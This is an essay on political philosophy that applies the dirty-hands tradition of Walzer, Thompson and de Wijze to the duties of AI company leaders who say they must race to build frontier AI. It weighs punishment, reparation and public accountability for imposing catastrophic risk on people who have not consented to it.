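# Publicity and accountability duties of AI leaders who race on grounds of necessity

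## Dirty hands and the argument that AI leaders must race

In political philosophy, a person has dirty hands when they commit a real moral wrong by doing what is right on the whole. Centuries ago, Machiavelli held that a good man who wants to found or reform a state must learn how not to be good. The modern debate began with the American political theorist Michael Walzer's *Political Action* (1973), which took the phrase from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre and argued that even the best leaders do not govern innocently.

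The idea of dirty hands bears on the heads of some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These executives say that the technology could be catastrophically dangerous, and that they build it because otherwise someone worse would. Even if they are right, they would still have obligations under the dirty-hands tradition. Walzer wants the person who commits a necessary wrong to accept a penalty for it, and Dennis Thompson, a theorist of democratic ethics, wants that person to defend it before the people in whose name they act.

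### The ward boss and the hidden bombs

In Walzer's first case, a candidate with a long record of principle is fighting an election that he ought to win. To win, he needs a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local party organiser who can deliver votes and wants school construction contracts for the next four years in return. The candidate puts off his aides when they raise the deal. Walzer finds this reluctance uninteresting if the ward boss merely makes him feel unclean, but the candidate may also have reasons for it. Some supporters back him because they think he would never make such a deal, and he may wonder whether he is tempted for the sake of the cause or of his own career. Walzer hopes that he will overcome these scruples, and wants him in particular to make the deal because he has them.

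In the second case, a politician wins office during a long colonial war on a promise of peace, and travels to the colonial capital to negotiate with the rebels. The city is in the middle of a terrorist campaign. His officials ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the rebels have hidden bombs that will go off in apartment buildings within twenty-four hours. He gives the order, though he believes that torture is always wrong and often said so in his campaign. Walzer thinks the politician is right to give the order but is guilty of a wrong in doing so, unlike St Augustine's melancholy soldier, who grieves over killing in a just war but has done no wrong. For Walzer, the politician's willingness to acknowledge and bear his guilt is the only evidence he can offer that he is good enough for politics.

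Both men chose their positions. Walzer allows that people probably have a right to avoid jobs in which they might have to do terrible things, but a politician who has sought power has given up that right.

### Excuse, justification and moral remainder

Walzer borrows a distinction between excuses and justifications from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Someone who offers an excuse typically admits a fault and pleads that they could hardly have done otherwise. Someone who offers a justification typically denies the fault and asserts their innocence. One sentence can do both. When Hamlet tells his mother "I must be cruel only to be kind", he first admits cruelty and pleads necessity, and then claims a good result. He never claims that he is not really being cruel. An executive who says "we must race so that AI turns out well" uses the same form, and it matters a good deal whether they mean "we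 must race" as an admission.

If they do, the next question is what they owe. Philosophers use the term moral remainder for what a person still owes or rightly regrets after a justified wrong, such as guilt, apology or repair. Fabian Wendt (2026), in *The Conduct of Politics*, gives a mundane example: if breaking into a stranger's car is your only way to reach a hospital, you may do it, but you still owe the owner something. On Wendt's account, a moral duty holds until the burden of keeping it passes some threshold. Past that point a stronger duty outweighs it, but a new duty arises to make up for the breach. The AI case is harder because nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction, so a developer would have to do whatever it owes for running that risk before the outcome is known.

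Many philosophers think the idea of dirty hands is confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* explains that defenders of dirty hands appear to say the same act is both wrong and not wrong. Kai Nielsen answers that an agent facing two evils should choose the lesser, and may feel guilty afterwards without being guilty. Absolutists instead avoid the paradox by holding that some acts are forbidden whatever the consequences, so nobody should get their hands dirty. Walzer's best reply is to utilitarians who want good people to feel guilty because the feeling makes them slow to break useful rules. He points out that a man who believes only that feeling guilty is useful has no reason to think he is guilty, and will probably stop feeling that way.

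I̶t̶

 also matters how grave the wrong is. Michael Stocker, whom Wendt follows here, requires a real violation or betrayal of a person, value or principle. Walzer himself later raised the bar much higher and kept dirty hands for a "supreme emergency", in which a whole community faces destruction, as Britain did in 1940. AI leaders who talk about extinction are talking about stakes of that size. The fit is awkward all the same. Britain had not built the thing it feared, whereas a frontier developer adds to the same kind of danger that it hopes to reduce.

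### The developers in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the main American frontier developers, release models quickly. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted twelve new models from the four between 7 October and 18 November 2026, and 44 over the year to that date. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days that month, and one from China's Alibaba in between. OpenAI, under Sam Altman, and Anthropic, under Dario Amodei, are nearly even. Michael Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) gave their best models the same score and put annualised revenue at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and ended the day worth about $1.3 trillion on its outstanding shares, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic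 raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI, which may list in 2027, was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

### The necessity claim

Racing here means building more capable AI at a pace that competitors set, and accepting risks that one would otherwise refuse. The necessity claim is the argument that a careful leader must race in this way.

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not this developer takes part.
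2. Some of the likely builders are worse, because they are more careless or have worse aims.
3. A careful developer at the frontier can make the outcome better than it would be if that developer stayed out.
4. So it is right for the careful developer to build, and to impose on others the risk that comes with building.

Anthropic has made nearly this argument. The company calls its position a "calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. A forum commenter, kouteiheika, quoted the passage with some scorn. The company's founding fits this reasoning. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the founders left OpenAI, worried that it was not on a path to develop AI safely, and started Anthropic in 2021. The two companies have competed closely since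 2023.

That history also shows a problem with the first premise. Each developer can truthfully say that the others will not stop, but it is also one of the developers its rivals are talking about when they say the same. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before its listing, interprets the company as saying that it will not slow down alone, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. So the premise may be true for any one company deciding by itself but false if they all decide together. An executive who relies on it should therefore explain what they have done to make a joint decision possible.

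The second premise has two versions. In one, the worse builder is a less careful company. In the other, it is an authoritarian state. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), both Altman and Amodei say that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries getting to AGI (roughly, AI that matches people in all areas) before countries like China do. The two versions need different evidence, because showing that a company is more careful than a competitor in San Francisco doesn't show how it compares with China. OpenAI has also used the second version to argue against rules on copyrighted material, an issue far removed from catastrophe.

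Most of the quantitative disagreement is about the third premise, and a little algebra makes it easier to see. Let R be the chance of catastrophe if a rival builds powerful AI first, C the chance if the careful developer does, and q the chance that the careful developer gets there first if it joins the race. Let b be the risk it removes in other ways, say by publishing safety research or pressing for regulation, and a the risk it adds by speeding everyone up. Granting premise 1, joining lowers the total risk only if

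q(R − C) + b > a.

With invented values of 20% for R, 10% for C and 25% for q, the first term is 2.5 percentage points. If b is one point, the developer does good on balance as long as its entry adds less than 3.5 points of risk through haste. I don't think anyone knows these quantities well enough to be confident whether the net effect is good or bad.

*Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*, a Reuters analysis in The Straits Times, points out the same difficulty in Anthropic's prospectus: the company holds that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, but more powerful AI is also more likely to behave in unexpected and dangerous ways.

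Even if the inequality holds, the conclusion needs a further moral step. Suppose a is one point in the example. The necessity claim then succeeds on its own terms, but everyone alive still faces a 17.5% chance of catastrophe, and the careful developer is now one of its possible causes. A utilitarian would find it sufficient that 17.5 is less than 20. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who has written a set of principles for the AGI race, sets a much stricter standard, that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.

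### The wrong at issue

The wrong, then, is exposing people to grave danger without their consent. This differs from both of Walzer's cases. The tortured prisoner is certain to be harmed, by people who intend it, while a developer intends no catastrophe and may never cause one. Exposing people to a risk can still wrong them if no harm results, though some would deny this. Drunk driving is illegal and ordinarily considered wrong even when the driver gets home safely, and Matthew Kramer, whose account of dirty hands Wendt discusses, counts extreme recklessness connected to severe harm as a form of evil conduct, alongside malice.

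The case against the developers is strongest on consent. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if it is not developed responsibly, and that the company cannot assure them its efforts to prevent this will succeed. Investors who read the warning can decline to buy shares, but neither they nor anyone else can opt out of the risk.

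### Executives and politicians

Walzer gives three reasons for singling out politicians from "the other entrepreneurs in an open society". They claim to act on our behalf, even in our name, while also serving themselves; they rule over us; and they use violence, or the threat of it, against both foreigners and us.

The first reason partly fits an AI executive. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, and the term "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in the prospectus, by the Los Angeles Times' count. The company thus claims to act for all of us, though humanity never appointed anyone to do so. The part about serving oneself fits easily. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Amodei and his six co-founders held stakes worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. The second reason fits less well, because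 an executive can't tax or imprison anyone, but part of it applies. Walzer says that the politician "takes chances for our greater good" that put some of us in danger, with a confidence in his own judgment that the rest of us know to be presumptuous. This closely describes the claim that AI leaders must race. The third reason hardly fits at all, since companies do not command police or armies.

The concept of dirty hands still applies to executives. Walzer grants that people get their hands dirty in private life too, and Stocker gives the example of a relative who lies about an affair to save a marriage. But executives lack a politician's mandate and the routine occasions that come with it, such as elections and parliamentary questions, when politicians have to answer for what they did.

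A leader may also reject the dirty-hands description and deny doing any wrong. The argument that democracies must get to AGI first is, by itself, a justification in Austin's sense, because whoever makes it claims a benefit and admits no fault. Leaders who make only this argument believe they have no moral remainder, that is, no wrong left to answer for. But they have still put other people in danger, and those people may reasonably want to hear the argument and judge it for themselves.

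### Accountability

Accountability is a relation between someone who acts and the people they must answer to, and it has three parts. The person must explain their conduct, including the reasons for it. Others must be able to question the explanation and judge it. Their judgment must be able to carry consequences, such as dismissal, a fine or the loss of power. A minister who explains a decision to parliament, faces a hostile committee and then loses office has gone through all three.

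People can receive some parts of accountability without the others. Buyers of Anthropic's shares received a long explanation in the prospectus, and they can judge the company and sell. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, they cannot remove its leaders, because a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely. When a chief executive publishes an essay on why the company must stay at the frontier, people who own no shares get an explanation, but the executive chooses when and how to give it, and they have no power to do anything about it.

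## Walzer's demand that rulers with dirty hands accept punishment

In the last part of *Political Action*, Walzer asks how a good person should live with a crime that politics required. He finds three answers, which he traces loosely to neoclassical, Protestant and Catholic thinking and illustrates with Machiavelli, the German sociologist Max Weber and the French writer Albert Camus respectively. He thinks each is partly right. They differ most over what penalty the wrongdoer bears and who decides it.

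### Machiavelli, Weber and Camus

Machiavelli's founders of states do terrible things. Romulus murders his brother, and Numa lies to the people. Walzer reads Machiavelli as holding that such acts are wrong even when they succeed, though readers often take his line "When the act accuses, the result excuses" to mean that good results justify the crime. If they did, Walzer argues, a ruler would only need to learn a more roundabout way of being good, whereas Machiavelli claims to teach him how not to be good. We judge by the results whether a ruler used cruelty well, but using it was bad either way. When he succeeds, people decide that the outcome was worth it or, more likely, forget his crimes while praising him. Machiavelli names no penalty for the wrong itself and doesn't describe what the ruler thinks of himself afterwards. Walzer guesses that he basks in his glory, though it is then hard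 to see why he was ever reluctant to do wrong.

In Weber's essay "Politics as a Vocation", the politician takes up violence knowing what it is, gives up his soul by doing so, and suffers for it ever after. Walzer wants politicians to have some of this self-awareness, but he distrusts the "suffering servant" who lies and sends people to their deaths with a heavy heart. Such a man says that nobody can know how much he suffers for doing his duty, and Walzer agrees, because the man himself decides how much to suffer. Walzer suspects him of masochism or hypocrisy, though he admits that the suspicion is often unfair. He also objects that this suffering never ends. He doesn't want rulers who have lost their souls, presumably because a man with no hope of recovering his has less reason to hold back the next time.

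Camus's play *The Just Assassins* is about Russian revolutionaries who kill for their cause and are prepared to die for having killed. The despotic government they are attacking executes them, which completes what they set out to do, and they die happy, with no excuses left to make. Walzer finds this a little bizarre, but he thinks it exaggerates a sensible doctrine, which he attributes to the Catholic Church, that the politician "commits a determinate crime, and he must pay a determinate penalty". After he has been punished, his hands are as clean as human hands can be. A determinate penalty has a fixed size and an end, and someone other than the wrongdoer sets it.

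In a footnote, Walzer describes a much milder penalty than the scaffold. Basil the Great, a fourth-century bishop, accepted that killing in war was not murder, but suggested that soldiers with unclean hands might abstain from communion for three years. Walzer adds that Basil had in mind a kind of impurity, which is close to guilt but not the same. Even so, the Church chooses this penalty, everyone can see it, and it ends, unlike the lifelong anguish Weber describes.

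### A penalty that nobody imposes

Walzer compares the just assassin to someone who practises civil disobedience. Both break a rule because they believe they should, and both acknowledge responsibility by accepting punishment. The state punishes the protester for breaking its law, but when a politician breaks a moral rule for reasons of state, Walzer admits, "no one provides the punishment". Few people try to enforce moral rules against the politician because he acts as an official. If they did, Walzer thinks, dirty hands would be no problem, since we would honour the politician for the good he did and punish him for the bad. But Walzer can find no authority outside the confessional to carry out the punishment.

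Walzer prefers the tradition that demands punishment, even though the punishment itself is missing, because it makes us at least imagine a penalty that fits, and to do that we have to look closely at the crime. Once Machiavelli's prince has started his career, only prudence limits what he does. Weber's hero can go as far as his own capacity for suffering allows, when the limit should be how much suffering the rest of us can bear. Similarly, when an executive says that the dangers of AI weigh on them, we can't judge from their distress how large the wrong is. To say what penalty would fit, someone would have to work out whom the company endangered, how gravely, and on what evidence.

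Walzer also gives practical reasons for punishment. A public penalty marks the act as wrong, which matters most when the act succeeded and everyone is inclined to forget that it was wrong. It limits the guilt, so that the politician can finish atoning and go on governing. It should also keep politicians from doing wrong on grounds of necessity too quickly or too often. They never know for certain that they have found the best way to the result they want, so they commit crimes that they only *think* ought to be committed.

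The last two purposes can work against each other. A leader can plan for a penalty that reliably ends the guilt, as a company plans for a fine. If the penalty is too light, the leader will treat accepting it as permission to act. Basil's three years, for example, would trouble a devout soldier but hardly anyone else.

Walzer argues that a good result may bring relief to a leader who knew an act was wrong, but gives the leader no reason to think it justified. He is responding to the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's view that the agent is guilty if the hoped-for good never arrives but can put down the guilt if it does. The victims might forgive the leader, but "history has no powers of absolution", he writes, and good outcomes usually have many causes besides the crime. If Walzer is right, what an AI developer owes for racing depends on its decision to expose other people to the danger,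 even if no harm follows.

### Whether someone who did right can deserve punishment

The philosophers Neil Levy and Tamar Meisels both accept that people sometimes get dirty hands, but deny that we should punish them for it. The political theorist Stephen de Wijze (2012) sets out and rejects their arguments in *Punishing 'Dirty Hands'*. Levy separates acting wrongly from being to blame. Someone who breaks a rule they had no way of knowing about may act wrongly without being to blame, while someone whose malicious plan happens to do good is still to blame. Levy holds that a person is blameworthy only if they could have avoided blame. In a real case of dirty hands they could not, so he concludes that they are blameless and that punishing them is immoral. Meisels compares punishing people with dirty hands to punishing the innocent. She sees no paradox in it and says "it is simply wrong", because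 the agent acted in good faith and with due caution, often at some risk to their own career.

Levy's objection to Walzer is serious, but it helps an AI executive less than it helps Walzer's politician. The politician arrives in a colonial capital where other people have already hidden the bombs, whereas the founder of an AI company could have stayed out of the business. For Levy's argument to cover the founder, staying out would have to be blameworthy too, which is plausible only if the company lowers the total risk. That is the most doubtful premise of the necessity claim, and if it is false, the founder passed up a blameless option.

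Levy also argues that anyone who justifies punishment purely by its consequences should judge the original act the same way, and by that standard a politician who chose the best available outcome did nothing wrong. De Wijze adds that deterrence makes little sense, because we would want the politician to do the same thing again. I think Walzer can answer De Wijze, because Walzer worried about people who plead necessity too readily, and a penalty deters them more than it deters people in real emergencies. A politician who is sure that bombs will kill hundreds of people may accept a prison sentence for using torture to stop them, but one who merely finds torture convenient probably won't.

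The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if all citizens share the guilt, as some theorists of democracy hold, then it is "massively hypocritical" to shame one agent while everyone else celebrates the results. But hypocrisy only counts against the punishers. A thief is still accountable for the theft even if the judge takes bribes. The charge of hypocrisy is also weaker when the person being punished is the head of an AI company, whom the public never elected and whose shares may be worth billions. It would be stronger if the people calling for punishment had happily invested in the race themselves.

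Walzer anticipates part of the difficulty at the end of his article, where he says that we cannot make the politician answer for his act without getting our own hands dirty, and that we must then find some way to answer for that ourselves. Meisels takes this as an admission that punishing him is immoral. The Stanford entry describes it as the start of a regress, in which we answer for punishing him, then for having punished ourselves, and so on. The penal theorist Leo Zaibert (2023), in *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands*, doesn't claim to solve this, but his view of punishment makes it less alarming. He thinks that all punishment is a case of dirty hands, because it deliberately makes someone suffer, and the suffering stays bad even when we are justified in causing it. If so, the regress applies equally when courts sentence burglars, and few people conclude that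 courts should stop doing that.

Zaibert has a different doubt, which is that Walzer's article ends with neat crimes and penalties after insisting at length that moral life is complicated. Zaibert does not expect a precise penal code to help. AI racing illustrates the problem. Walzer's politician gives one order about one prisoner, but a developer trains and releases many models over many years, and it is hard to say where one crime ends and the next begins. Anyone setting a precise penalty would first have to choose what to count, perhaps each decision to train a model that the company itself considers dangerous.

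### De Wijze's case for punishment

De Wijze wants to keep the punishment but agrees that the usual reasons for it don't work. He points out that Walzer draws on all the standard theories of punishment. When Walzer says that the politician must be punished for a moral crime, he sounds like a retributivist, who punishes because the wrongdoer deserves it. Elsewhere he wants punishment to express disapproval, or to prevent hasty crimes in future. De Wijze thinks that all these theories require an act to be either right or wrong, so they fail when an act is both. A retributivist, for example, would have to punish someone for doing the right thing from the right motive. De Wijze offers three other reasons for punishment instead.

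De Wijze calls the first catharsis. He adapts it from the legal scholar Stephen Garvey's account of atonement, in which a wrongdoer repents, apologises, makes reparation and does penance, and the community then takes them back. Only penance carries over easily to dirty hands. The politician cannot honestly promise never to do it again, and can apologise only for violating a person's rights, not for making the wrong choice. Still, he argues, penance lets the politician acknowledge the wrong, regain good standing and show the victim that the necessity of the act did not cancel their rights. If the politician acted in a public role, the penance must be public too, and the proper authorities must enforce it.

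This gives a good reason to offer someone a penalty, but it less clearly gives others the right to impose one, because a politician who feels no need for cleansing could decline. Victims have a stronger claim, and they are central to de Wijze's second justification, the recognition of evil suffered. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that an evil extends beyond the deed and the wrongdoer to the people who suffer it. By accepting punishment, the wrongdoer recognises those people as human beings who matter. De Wijze has in mind revolutionaries and politicians whose passion to relieve suffering led them to commit terrible crimes, because they could not see that a justified act might also be terribly wrong.

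I find this argument the most persuasive of the three when applied to AI. A developer that believes it is saving humanity is tempted to treat the people it endangers as a number in a calculation that may well come out in its favour. A penalty would remind the developer that each of those people had a claim not to be put in danger. The argument applies even if no catastrophe has happened, provided that exposing people to risk is enough to wrong them.

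The third justification is causal responsibility, and de Wijze uses it to answer Levy directly. The British philosopher Bernard Williams observed that a lorry driver who unintentionally causes something terrible can feel a regret that no bystander could share. Oedipus never meant to kill his father or marry his mother, yet he blinded himself and went into exile. De Wijze concludes that punishment can be appropriate without blame, but these examples don't establish that. Most of us would expect the blameless driver to feel dreadful and perhaps to visit the family, and would be appalled if a court jailed him. Oedipus chose his own penalty, which is what Walzer disliked in Weber's hero. The argument also requires that some harm has occurred, so it hardly applies to a developer whose gamble has so far succeeded.

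De Wijze doesn't specify the size of the penalty, but he says it must not be cruel, it must be proportionate to the wrong, and those who set it should have more discretion than they have with ordinary offenders. For politicians, he mentions punishments ranging from criminal trials and removal from office to social ostracism, and some of these have counterparts for executives. He knows of no existing criminal law that allows punishment for an act it accepts as justified, so a court that accepted a plea of necessity would normally have to acquit the defendant.

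### Reparation

Walzer mentions another possibility in a footnote. In a 1968 article, the American philosopher Robert Nozick suggested, much as Wendt does, that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may still have a duty to make reparations. Nozick didn't call this guilt, though Walzer thinks the two are closely connected. Levy, too, would have society compensate the people wronged, on behalf of everyone responsible.

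Reparation avoids the objection about desert, since people can owe compensation without being to blame. It also directs attention to the victim, whereas much writing on dirty hands dwells on the politician's soul. But it does less to mark the act as wrong, since we also compensate landowners when we build a road across their fields, without thinking we have done wrong. De Wijze also raises the practical difficulty of deciding what would compensate the tortured prisoner. The prisoner might be owed his freedom, a public apology, money or some combination of these, and Levy does not say which.

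For AI developers, reparation suits limited harms better than catastrophic ones. A company could pay the people its systems injure. For the risk of extinction, Nozick's suggestion of reparation could replace a penalty only if the company had to pay it in advance and the amount were large enough to change what the company does.

### Whether the wrongdoer must suffer

Public remorse is easier to produce than punishment or reparation. In *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, the political theorist Demetris Tillyris (2019) doubts that remorse deserves the importance philosophers give it. He attacks what he calls the "no pain, no gain" hypothesis, that good politicians must anguish over their dirty deeds. His main example is Hoederer, the communist leader in Sartre's *Dirty Hands*. Walzer suspected Hoederer of being a suffering servant. Tillyris thinks this is a mistake, because Hoederer calmly says that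 he lies when he must, and he is entirely at ease with what politics demands even though he knows the harm his acts do.

Tillyris believes that this should change how we judge politicians and make us warier of a "culture of contrition". If a politician can understand the harm his decisions cause without suffering over it, then whether he appears anguished or calm is poor evidence of his character. Tillyris also objects to the Catholic model that Walzer prefers, because it treats dirty hands as a passing disruption, after which a ritual restores harmony, whereas politics dirties people's hands all the time.

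Walzer can accept much of this. He objected to Weber that private suffering is unreliable, and a fine or a dismissal works whether or not the person suffers. But he cannot give up the belief behind the guilt. He illustrates this with a firing squad in which some of the rifles hold blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he fired a fatal shot. A soldier who thinks the execution is right may reasonably take comfort from this. But if a soldier believes the prisoner is innocent, takes part for some overriding reason, and is comforted by the blanks, Walzer says his belief was not morally serious.

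The claim that someone else would build dangerous AI anyway can comfort a developer in much the same way, since it suggests that the company's own work may make no difference. If an executive stops worrying after hearing this claim, they were perhaps never very worried about doing wrong.

### Supreme emergency

Necessity becomes much harder to plead once it means a supreme emergency. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer used the idea to justify the British bombing of German cities until roughly the end of 1941. He thought deliberately killing civilians was gravely immoral, but that a Nazi victory was likely enough, and would have been terrible enough, to override the prohibition on it. He condemned the later bombing of Germany and the atomic attacks on Japan as simply immoral. By 2004, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he had confined dirty hands to emergencies of this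 kind. The deal with the ward boss plainly doesn't qualify, and torture to save a few hundred people probably doesn't either.

Under the higher bar, an AI leader can't justify racing by the need to protect market share or win an ordinary commercial contest. Human extinction is clearly grave enough, since Walzer ranks it above even the loss of a community. But the leader has to show that racing prevents extinction, not just that AI could cause it.

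The Stanford entry criticises Walzer for conflating the survival of a community's members with the survival of its way of life, and notes that people have often adapted to quite harsh changes in how they live. People who say that democracies must reach AGI before China are usually defending a way of life. That may be well worth defending, but it is a weaker excuse for risking everyone's lives, including those of people who already live under other governments.

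It is also uncertain whether a company can make the plea. Walzer reserves it mainly for political leaders, whose first task is to protect their community, and he reluctantly extends it to groups without a state only when they face something like genocide. He harshly criticizes terrorists who claim to act as a last resort, calling such a resort "ideologically last, not last in an actual series of actions". The Stanford entry criticizes him for never asking whether governments tried other options first. That is a good question for anyone who pleads necessity, and a developer could answer it by listing what it tried before it decided to race.

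The 1941 date also raises the question of when the emergency would be over. The entry discusses a ruler who inherits an unjust war and may have to continue it briefly to end it safely. Such a ruler must also try to change the policies and alliances that led to the war, or the appeal to necessity "should ring hollow". A developer that helps sustain the race has at least as strong a duty to try to end it.

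## Thompson's demand for public defence in a democracy

Walzer's politician has to live with what he did, and Walzer asks what the rest of us should do to him. Thompson argued in *Political Ethics and Public Office* (1987) that writers who frame the problem this way miss the difference democracy makes. They had mostly written about princes, who needed nobody's permission, and revolutionaries, who did not yet have a state. An elected leader, however, acts in citizens' name and is supposed to have their agreement.

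### The dilemma of consent

*Political Accountability and Moral Pollution* (De Wijze, 2014) quotes the dilemma that Thompson draws from this. If officials get citizens' consent to a wrong, they are not "uniquely guilty", because the citizens agreed to it too. If they act without consent, they commit a further wrong by violating the democratic process. They also damage the "conditions of moral discourse" that citizens need to judge whether the original decision was justified.

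Suppose Walzer's politician had asked parliament whether to torture the rebel leader, and parliament had voted for it. The prisoner would suffer just as much, but the politician would no longer bear the guilt alone. If he instead gives the order in secret, he wrongs both the prisoner and the citizens, who elected him partly because he condemned torture. Secrecy also prevents anyone outside his office from asking whether the prisoner knew where the bombs were, or whether the police could have emptied the buildings.

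This loss of outside scrutiny matters most when a leader claims necessity. The claim depends on facts that other people could check and on a weighing of harms that they might reject. A leader who hides the act prevents them from checking, and can afterwards offer only his own word that it was necessary.

De Wijze takes Thompson to mean that in a democracy the rightness of an act depends on whether citizens openly agreed to it. That is hard to accept, because a majority that openly votes for torture still wrongs the prisoner. Thompson doesn't equate democracy with majority rule, though. In *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of Thompson's book, Dobel (1988) notes that Thompson also requires collective deliberation and publicity. But AI leaders face a problem even if open agreement doesn't determine whether an act is right. A hidden act may have been right, but the people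 in whose name the leader did it have no good reason to believe so.

### From the leader's conscience to the citizens' judgment

Thompson's encyclopedia entry *Political Ethics* (2018) explains how this changes Walzer's question. Regardless of how the leader feels, citizens need to know how to hold leaders to account for decisions that had to be secret, and what they and the state owe the victims.

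In *The Paradoxes of Political Ethics*, a speech to American government ethics officers, Thompson (1991) said that officials primarily serve citizens, not their superiors or even their own consciences. He gave the example of Senator Alan Cranston, one of five senators who faced an ethics investigation for helping the banker Charles Keating with federal regulators. Cranston objected to being judged by how his conduct would look to a reasonable person. He said that such a person was mythical, whereas he had been there and knew he had acted properly. Thompson replied that the attitude "only I can judge" is out of place in a democracy.

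Thompson argued that citizens can't see an official's motives, so they have to judge by the circumstances. If an official accepts favours from an interested group, past experience entitles people to conclude that the favours influenced him, even if they did not. The same reasoning applies to an executive whose shares gain value when the company races. The executive may sincerely say that money played no part in the decision, but listeners can accept that sincerity and still want evidence that doesn't depend on the executive's self-knowledge.

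Hall (2026), in *Seductions of Power*, gives leaders a reason to want such evidence too. Leaders often invoke necessity falsely, and the hope of glory makes them poor judges of their own case. Hall notes that a politician whose security officials ask him to authorise torture will always hear that this time it really is necessary. The imaginary hidden-bomb case also assumes that torture will work, which no real politician can know. He quotes the writer Ariel Dorfman, who observed that torturers generally think of themselves as guardians of the common good. Hall writes about politicians who use violence, but an executive who hopes to be remembered for saving humanity from careless AI faces a similar temptation.

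Hall concludes that people who care about responsible politics should largely stop thinking in terms of dirty hands, because the idea flatters leaders who want to break the rules. This objection is stronger against Walzer, who relies on leaders to tell when a wrong is necessary, than against Thompson, who asks other people to check the leader's judgment.

### Before, during and after the act

Citizens can consent in advance by agreeing to general rules. For instance, they may allow police officers to pose as criminals without themselves learning who the suspects are. While an operation is under way, elected representatives can hear about it behind closed doors and object. Afterwards the leader can reveal it and face a committee, a court or the voters. Thompson's chapter on dirty hands has headings for generalising, mediating and reviewing a decision, which seem to correspond to judgment before,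 during and after it. Dobel reports that Thompson wants rules that settle beforehand when officials may keep a secret and for how long, with oversight in the meantime and public records later. Thompson accepts that oversight sometimes fails and that later judgment comes after the damage.

De Wijze thinks that judgment after the event is usually the only realistic kind, because politicians facing imminent danger have no time to consult. Hall doubts that citizens would have enough information even then, and an AI catastrophe might leave nobody to judge. Lack of time is also a weaker excuse for a developer. Walzer's politician has twenty-four hours, but developers prepare for a large training run well before it begins. They have time to tell legislators what risk they expect to take and to ask for rules. They could still do this even if they might fall behind competitors while waiting for an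 answer.

### Whether democratic dirty hands are possible

Some writers go further than Thompson and require consent in advance. According to de Wijze, the philosopher Sissela Bok holds that deception is acceptable in a democracy only if the appropriate institutions have debated it and agreed to it beforehand. Police deception can pass this test, unlike a useful lie that a president thinks of on the day of a crisis.

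The political scientists David Shugarman and S. L. Sutherland reject the idea of democratic dirty hands, in which a leader violates democratic principles as well as ordinary morality for the public good. Shugarman compares the phrase to "free slave". His example is Walzer's deal with the ward boss, which he thinks corrupts the election that is supposed to give the candidate authority. Sutherland objects to a lone hero deciding when to break the rules. One person's judgment is unreliable, especially in a hurry, so she wants public institutions to decide instead.

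De Wijze replies that democracies also have ruthless enemies, and that their leaders will sometimes find that every effective response is immoral. "Democratic governance is not a suicide pact between citizens and their leaders," he writes. He denies that theorists of dirty hands regard such cases as normal politics, and he denies that the cases require a lone hero. A committee can get its hands dirty, and so could a whole electorate that voted for a humanitarian war knowing that innocent people would die. He points out that Shugarman himself allows immoral acts in extreme situations, such as when people are defending themselves, when someone has subverted democracy, or when nothing else is left to try.

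De Wijze seems right that democratic dirty hands are possible. If Shugarman accepts the extreme cases, he can't also call them a contradiction. But this doesn't answer Sutherland's worry about judgment. De Wijze grants that public judgment may be more reliable in ordinary politics, but sets it aside in emergencies because leaders have to act quickly on little information. An AI leader can use only half of this reply. Information about future AI is certainly scarce, but the executive lacks it too, which is a reason to let other people test the executive's guesses.

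### Clean gloves

The philosopher Martin Hollis would consider Thompson's demand naive. De Wijze quotes his view that voters license politicians to get results, and that politicians succeed only if they operate partly "beyond our ken and our control". A minister who pays kidnappers to release hostages can hardly announce it first, and may have to deny it afterwards to avoid encouraging more kidnappings. The minister would then have done a justified wrong and lied about it for the same good reason. De Wijze agrees that consulting citizens might defeat the purpose of the act, even if there were time to do it.

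Bellamy (2010) says in *Dirty hands and clean gloves* that a democratic prince needs to wear clean gloves, meaning he must appear to have done no wrong. He thinks this need restrains leaders as well as disguising their wrongdoing, because force and guile can't entirely replace the willing consent of the governed. He also blames citizens for some of the hypocrisy, since they require politicians to seem cleaner than anyone in politics can be.

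*How dirty can democratic hands get?*, a reply to Bellamy, objects that he treats politicians as knowing the public interest better than the people who elected them. That view patronises voters and fits badly with democracy. Clean gloves also restrain only a leader who fears exposure. A minister who is sure that nobody will discover a payment can make it as large as he likes. Clean gloves therefore work best where journalists, courts and rivals are already trying to uncover what leaders hide.

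Hollis's argument fits companies badly because it relies on voters having licensed the politician, and no one has licensed an AI executive to deceive them for their own good. Bellamy notes that we accept that supermarkets serve us for profit but are dismayed to find similar motives in politicians, whom we expect to serve the public. A developer that openly raced for money would have little need to appear morally clean, but one that says it races for humanity is asking for the kind of trust we give politicians, so it can't answer questions about its motives by appealing to ordinary business standards.

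### Whether citizens share the dirt

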